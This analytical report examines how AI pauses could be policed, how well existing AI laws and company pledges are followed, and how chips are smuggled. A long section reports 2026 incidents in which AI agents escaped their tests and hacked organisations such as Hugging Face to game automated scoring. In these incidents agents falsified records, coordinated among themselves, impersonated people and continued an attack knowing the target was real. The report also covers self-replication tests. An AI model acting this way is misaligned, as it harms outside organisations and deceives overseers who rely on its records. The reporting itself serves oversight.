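### Why time to respond shrinks during a pause

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause could last if each country would cheat whenever it would benefit from cheating. His answer depends on the time between the start of a violation and the point when a response becomes useless.

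Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower doesn't catch up in six months, because it has less and less left to learn as it gets closer. With a constant research speed a, a gap G between the two countries, and a share δ of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning, the time to catch up is

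T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ.

In his main example, which also allows research to accelerate, T is 12 months at the start of the pause.

Gan assumes that both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause, although neither uses it to build better AI. The visible gap between them therefore stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later would close it faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two, which leaves about half as much time to respond.

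Less time means that inspectors have to work harder. If monitoring uncovers violations at an average rate of m per month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the deal, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the deal collapses into a race. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383.

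But monitoring costs each country 27m in the example, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. This caps m at about 0.056, so the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the agreement no longer benefits both sides enough to survive.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain the agreement through month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that a cheat could no longer catch up before everyone restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't sustain an agreement even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the 18.9 months falls to 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which rules out an agreement from the start at the normal monitoring cost.

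Gan stresses that he chose these inputs rather than estimated them. No evidence supports the payoffs, and 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. If all that mattered was reaching the most advanced AI first, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, because the leader would still win after restarting. The more robust result is that a pause becomes harder to police if the countries keep building data centres during it.

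At the start of the pause, Gan's model requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because that is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. If a single success could cause a catastrophe, other countries might want to reduce that chance to 5%. They would then need nearly eight times as much monitoring, which would lower each country's payoff by about 6.7 against a gain of 1.5. With the payoffs Gan assumes, governments would refuse. They might accept if they thought a violation could kill everyone, but then the threat to restart the race would be less believable, because racing would be so dangerous. When Gan uses the high risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

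His cheat is also much stronger than the one in Plan A, because it runs its whole normal research programme in secret. Inspectors would have to miss what was happening in the largest data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring those a solvable problem. If the cheat had only 1.5% of its usual compute, its own research would be about eight times slower, because research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of compute. By the formula for T, catching up would then take about 34 months instead of 16. (The 16 is longer than Gan's 12 because the formula leaves out acceleration.) The time only about doubles because the cheat gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader, which takes no compute in the model.

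### Cheaper training and leaked research

Limits on compute weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, for a training run of the same length. A project that is difficult to conceal today would by then be one that analysts couldn't distinguish from a supermarket in satellite images.

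Eventually a violator might not need specialized chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Alexander's blog, cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could recruit that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. But after five years of progress at the same rate, training a model as capable as today's best would take between 0.02% and 0.04% of the world's devices.

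Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery during a halt could defeat the limits with little warning, so their treaty would restrict research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including some meant to find covert projects. But relying on informers is risky, since the huge staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme kept it secret for years.

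Plan A takes the opposite approach and would make most research public. Neither country could then gain a secret lead, and outsiders could check claims about safety. But a covert project could read the research too. In the comments on its list of open questions, the AI Futures Project explains that its scenario slows the development of new algorithms and relies on more compute for progress because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

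A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* thinks this is not enough. He expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and he would make it a crime to share advanced AI research. Another commenter replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which would make such a discovery less likely. A third points out that secrecy wouldn't protect the agreement if inspectors from both governments knew the algorithm, because either government could then use it secretly. If someone does find such an algorithm, neither the plan in *AI 2040* nor a ban on sharing research provides a good way to police its use.

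A covert project could also skip most of the work by stealing a finished model. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a computer file, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. In the scenario, the two countries quickly become confident that they can prevent such theft, and they resume development in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says they could extend the pause if they weren't confident, but it lists as an open question whether anyone could tell early on if theft was preventable. MIRI's treaty would avoid much of this problem if governments adopted it in time to prevent such models from being trained.

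## How well AI companies and chip traders have followed the rules so far

No government has yet had to enforce an international limit on AI, so nobody can check the models of covert projects against a real case. But narrower AI laws are in force, AI companies have made public promises about safety, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Researchers, auditors and prosecutors have examined how well people follow some of these rules and found many apparent violations, but they could seldom work out a compliance rate.

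### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain software to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must post the results online and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested compliance a few months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

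Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the 5% isn't a compliance rate. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same program and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

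One employer replied that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York because of the law, but in the count it looks the same as an employer that ignored the law.

Some employers probably did hide bad results. American regulators start to suspect discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Only 9 of 386 comparisons in the published audits fell below that level. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring programs fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Posting a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and such a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine of at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

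The city's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a state comptroller's audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency in charge had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

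If all 17 problems were real, the agency noticed about 6% of them. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, so an employer with a 6% chance of paying it would expect to lose about $32,000. An employer that posted nothing ran even less risk, because the agency reviewed only posted audits. The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### California's law on frontier AI

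California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reports that companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published similar documents before the law took effect, so meeting the publication requirement required little new work.

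The duty to follow the framework led to a dispute within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classified it as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards meant to stop such a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only if the high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods.

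OpenAI has an interest in that reading, but the text may allow it. A company that writes its own rules can make them vague, and it can change them later if it publishes the change and its reasons. As a result, a company is easier to punish under the law if it breaks a specific promise than if it never makes one.

Outsiders will find it hard to measure compliance with California's law. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymous yearly totals, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law also protects employees who report violations, and these employees may be the best source of information about what happens inside a company.

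Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists several changes:

- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though they must give the state a confidential summary.
- A false statement doesn't break the law if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.
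- Some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm.

For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales. The harm requirement may matter more, because losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. So if an AI hacks another company, as OpenAI's did to the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident may fall outside that category.

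California has also turned to laws much older than SB 53. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards or oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if true, this doesn't show that OpenAI obeyed the law, since the other labs may have broken it too. The same month, four nonprofit groups sued five AI companies, including OpenAI, under the unfair-competition law in Irreplaceable Education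 Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

The Attorney General's office says it doesn't know how large the problem is, because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports and is cooperating. No court has yet decided who is right.

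### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

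The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

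At least 30 companies had apparently not published a required document a year after the duty began. We can't calculate a compliance rate because there is no published count of all the providers the rule covers. Some of the 30 may not have broken any rule, since providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

The EU also offers a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, saying it went beyond the law. Companies may comply in other ways, so refusing to sign isn't a violation, but it leaves the AI Office with more to check.

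The AI Office has paid most attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient. In November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report will miss some incidents if, as she added, the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

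It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, both companies could have complied fully with the rules for general-purpose models while their AI was hacking other organizations.

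By early December 2026, the European Commission had announced no finding against Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

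Companies have also promised to do things that no law required at the time. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and protect them from theft. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded these companies and Apple, which had since joined, on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero.

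The grades measure public evidence of compliance. A company that scored zero disclosed nothing that earned credit, but it may still have security measures, and companies have good reasons to keep some of those secret. A high score may only show that a company is good at describing what it does. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way that others can verify.

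The wording also left a large gap, because the first seven companies' promises covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could release a model as powerful as its rivals' best, and the promises wouldn't apply.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework was to set the levels at which risks became too severe to accept, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those levels. Four more companies joined later. The research organization METR, which tracks these frameworks, counted 12 companies that had published one in 2025, so a substantial minority of the 20 had missed a voluntary deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft on time, but it applied only to future models, and xAI then missed its own deadline for a final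 version by about three months.

It is easy to see whether a company has published a framework, but much harder to tell whether the company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a full safety report. Google said it was keeping the commitments. They called for public transparency but set no deadline for such a report, so no neutral party could settle the dispute.

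A company can also change its promise instead of breaking it. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and its new policy does not commit it to pause if it has no significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while others continued would not make the world safer. This argument also served its interests, since keeping the pledge would have hurt its competitive position. But the argument may still be right, because a pause by one company does little if rivals overtake it with fewer precautions.

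Anthropic gave up its most important promise by changing its policy, and the change itself didn't violate the policy. Someone who measured compliance with the policy in force at each moment could therefore find no violation. The whaling nations' generous quotas similarly made high compliance easy.

In September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it couldn't be fined, though it might lose favour with the government or the public. It is too recent for anyone to have measured compliance.

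### Smuggled chips

The clearest cases of deliberate evasion involve hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia has made most of these chips, and it sells many of them through server manufacturers and distributors. A smuggler usually sets up a company outside China, buys servers containing the chips in the company's name and ships them to China.

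In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press investigations and other public evidence. The *Financial Times* estimated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. That would be about 16,000 chips at the prices it reported, roughly $500,000 for a set of eight.

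Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of its chips. His statement is weak evidence compared with court records that describe how traders diverted chips, because Nvidia earns money on a chip wherever it ends up and opposed tighter controls.

Compliance may still look very good by number of chips, because the median estimate of a year's smuggling, 140,000 chips, is less than 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide today. But the smuggled chips would fill 14 data centres of 10,000 chips each, which is about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Anyone worried about a covert project would care much more about those data centres than about the other 99% of chips.

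Several prosecutions show how the evasion works:

- In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips.
- In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.
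- In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people. They alleged that the group had sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in South-East Asia, many of which went on to China, and had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors.

The dummy servers show that counting hardware may not be enough to verify an AI agreement, because an inspector who only counts boxes can't tell a working server from an empty one. Unlike a tanker's ballast tanks, a server can also be moved to another country before an inspector arrives. Tracking every chip from the factory, as some have proposed, would make this kind of fraud harder because each chip's identity or location would have to be verified.

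The export rules also changed while the cases were under way. On the day the Justice Department announced the Hao Global case, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips, one of the models in the case, to approved customers in China. The announcement didn't make the earlier exports legal, but similar sales could later go ahead with a licence. A fall in smuggling after such a change might only mean that the government had stopped forbidding the trade.

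Chinese companies can often rent advanced chips in data centres abroad without breaking the export rules, which mainly control where the hardware goes. Even if enforcement stopped all smuggling, they could still get access to chips this way.

### Why the absence of fines proves little

These rules fail, or seem to fail, in different ways, and checkers have different difficulties with each.

| Rule or promise | Who checked | Result | Main obstacle |
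|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring law | Students, then state auditors | 5% of employers with an audit report, and at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies | Employers decide whether the law covers them |
| California's SB 53 | A watchdog group | One alleged breach, which OpenAI disputes | Companies write the frameworks themselves |
| EU duties for AI models | The AI Office | More than 30 companies without a training-data summary | No total to compare with, and doubtful coverage of research |
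| 2023 White House promises | Academic researchers | Average grade a little over 50% | Only public disclosures count |
| Seoul promises | METR and others | 12 companies with a framework in 2025 | Nobody can inspect whether companies follow them |
| US chip export controls | Think tanks, journalists and prosecutors | Roughly 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024 | Smugglers hide the destination |

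An unclear rule lets a company avoid its duties without deceiving anyone. Even a clear rule may go unenforced if nobody inspects, and a company may decide to accept the penalties if they are small. Smugglers know the rule covers them and go to a lot of trouble to evade it. Clearer definitions would help in New York, but they would not stop smugglers from using a warehouse full of dummy servers.

When a regulator has fined nobody, it may be because everyone complied, but also because it never looked. How much the absence of a fine reveals depends on d, the probability that a violation would have led to a fine by now. Suppose that an observer at first considers a company equally likely to be complying or violating, and that complying companies never receive fines. If the company hasn't received a fine, the probability that it is complying becomes

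1 ÷ (2 − d).

The probability rises from 50% to only 50.5% if d is 2%, but to 91% if d is 90%. Danish tax on wages is close to the second case, and AI regulation is much closer to the first. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of AI models only since August 2026, and a European investigation can take years.

The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of how many violations occur. Smuggling cases may have increased in 2025 and 2026 because smuggling grew, or because prosecutors gave it more attention. California's suit against OpenAI doesn't show how common violations are either. Hugging Face discovered the break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. If an AI company broke a rule without harming anyone outside it, the violation might go unnoticed.

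## AI systems that exceeded their authorised limits in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI systems broke into computers that their developers had not meant them to access. The systems were running as agents, which work through a task in many steps and can run programs or browse the web without a person approving each one. Nobody had asked them to attack the real organisations they attacked, and it usually took days or months for anyone to trace what they had done. These incidents are the best evidence so far on one kind of unregulated AI, systems that exceed their own developers' limits.

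### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure their full ability. It also tried to seal them off from the internet and from each other.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process data for Hugging Face's live site and downloaded four private collections of code. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of one of those systems, they had administrator-level access to several computer clusters.

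OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

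The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the agent records that the investigators examined. The falsifications were small, but they would worry a regulator who planned to rely on such records, since false catch reports hid Soviet whaling for decades. The investigators' figures are approximate because they had too much material to read and left much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though METR says the report notes any important removals.

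OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Some had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security alarm went off, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. OpenAI then closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

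Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. METR reports that it wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm. Agents running on another unreleased model had found material left by the earlier agents and used it to take over part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI then shut down the tests and the research models, but did not find and switch off one remaining version until 29 July.

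The known damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests.

### Breaches that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, a model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations. The earliest breaches dated from April, and Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, the day after it began looking. By the end of the month it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

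Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 obtained a company's passwords and other credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers before an automatic security system removed it about an hour later.

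The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that a target was real. Anthropic is cautiously hopeful that newer models behave better, but acknowledges that three incidents under different conditions can't establish this. It also considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to training failures. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that explanation, which fits Opus 4.7 least well.

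The models stayed out of real organisations' systems in all but six of 141,006 runs, or 99.996% of the time. At the same rate, a company that carried out a million such runs would still expect about 43 break-ins. Even if only five companies are regulated, each can launch thousands of agents in a day. Agents also don't necessarily act independently. The ones that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another, so a single failure of isolation led to hundreds of violations.

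Breaches also happen outside hacking tests. In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

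Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released in November:

- **19 June, Australian time:** The agent broke into the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past agent activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that the government uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day.
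- **15 September:** The government took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. At a parliamentary hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

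The full number of incidents is unknown. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unintended activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California's lawsuit alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Neither figure is a count of successful break-ins. Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) describes attacks found by outside researchers that OpenAI had not disclosed, including one on the University of New Mexico.

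### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference may be smaller than it looks, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

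In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that alert people stopped them rather than any reliable technical barrier.

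The agents didn't escape from anything in these tests, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not explicitly forbidden the agents to deceive people outside the exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That can't be the full explanation, because agents broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. The 21% therefore measures what Mythos 5 does under very permissive conditions and is a poor guide to how the public version behaves.

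### Whether such a system could copy itself

A developer can stop an agent by switching off the computers it runs on, unless the agent has copied its model's weights to computers elsewhere and can keep the model running there. AISI has tested models for the abilities needed to do this.

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine with the hardest version of each task. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to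 60% in 2025, but it still judged models unlikely to succeed in the real world.

AISI made that judgement before the models in the 2026 incidents were released, and those models showed some of the abilities in real systems. OpenAI's agents took control of another company's computers. Mythos 5 was less successful at getting money. It needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get funds for the number, but failed. It then found an email provider that did not require one.

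Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the company's systems in these incidents. This shows little about whether they could have, because the models were trying to pass hacking tests and copying themselves would not have helped.

### Known companies and unknown outsiders

The models in all these incidents came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers in the world, rather than from the covert project or reckless foreign laboratory that the argument that one AI would be enough often brings to mind. A rule that covered only a handful of leading companies would have applied to both. Officials also knew whom to question, and within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 American states were demanding answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

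The pattern may partly reflect who looked for incidents. Large developers keep detailed records of what their agents do, and after July they searched those records. The Australian government and at least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. If an agent run by someone who kept no records had broken into the same systems, the incident might never have appeared on any list.

One incident in October did involve an outsider. An independent researcher was testing an agent built with ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how the agent left its test environment and broke into WorkOS, an American software company. The agent took customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges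 intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the company noticed after five days, when the mass download was already over. The researcher came forward and said that they had deleted the data, neither of which a criminal would have had any reason to do.

ARTEX's author stopped publishing the code in October, after the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used it. By then people had made more than 12,000 copies. CrowdStrike also says that a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and it confirmed break-ins at nine. People chose the targets and steered the agents in that campaign, so this was a case of people breaking the law with a new tool rather than an AI exceeding its limits. The campaign shows that rules on the leading developers can't cover everyone who can run a dangerous agent, although those developers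 still have the most capable models.

### What the containment of these agents is worth

No incident found so far shows an AI defeating a regulatory regime. None of these agents had to evade an international inspectorate or a limit on chips, and their operators could switch them off once they knew what was happening. The agents' goals were also narrow. Anthropic saw no sign in its six runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score.

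Most of the incidents ended without anyone stopping them. The attack on Hugging Face had faded about a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, and the breaches at Anthropic's victims and the Medicare portal had ended long before anyone found them. Among these cases, only AISI caught its agents while they were still active. A system that tried to keep going would have had weeks or months to do so.

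OpenAI's monitoring improved. On 20 September another agent got out of its test environment during training, and the company detected this within minutes, but according to California's complaint the run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in. Two hours is a short time for a company to respond, but the agents in July took less than 13 hours to gain control of much of Hugging Face's network, and a more capable system might take less than two.

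Some defences worked. The software maintainer rejected the malicious code, an automatic system removed Mythos 5's package, and Hugging Face had replaced two stolen credentials by the time OpenAI called. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions can resist a misbehaving AI, at least if it is no better at hacking than these AIs were.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and keeping control of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He made the forecast while arguing for slower AI development. In November the American homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence had caused a series of outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft. Investigators and the companies traced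 the outages to causes such as a software bug and a router installation, and reported no evidence that AI was involved.

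## How far the historical cases carry over to AI

AI regulation covers activities as different as training a frontier model and screening job applicants, so no single historical rule is a good guide to all of it. A past rule is a useful guide to a new one if the two are alike in what leads people to comply and what limits the damage when they don't.

### Seven features to compare

The likelihood of a violation depends on how many actors can break the rule, how visible a violation would be, what the violator would gain, and what legal substitutes are available. Whether the rule can survive a violation depends on how much harm a single violation does and how much time there is to respond. The faster the technology changes, the sooner these assessments become outdated.

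| Rule | Who could break it | Visibility of a violation | Gain from breaking it | Legal substitutes | Harm from one violation | Time to respond | Change in the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | A few large chemical makers and some small factories | High in the air, lower on the ground | Cheaper materials | Good | Small | Years | Slow |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Most states with a chemical industry | High for attacks, low for hidden stocks | Terror and some military advantage | Conventional weapons | Up to thousands of deaths | Years to find stocks, minutes in an attack | Slow |
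| Biological weapons treaty | States with good laboratories, and increasingly smaller groups | Very low | Uncertain military advantage | Other weapons | From a few deaths to a pandemic | Days or weeks after a release | Fast in recent decades |
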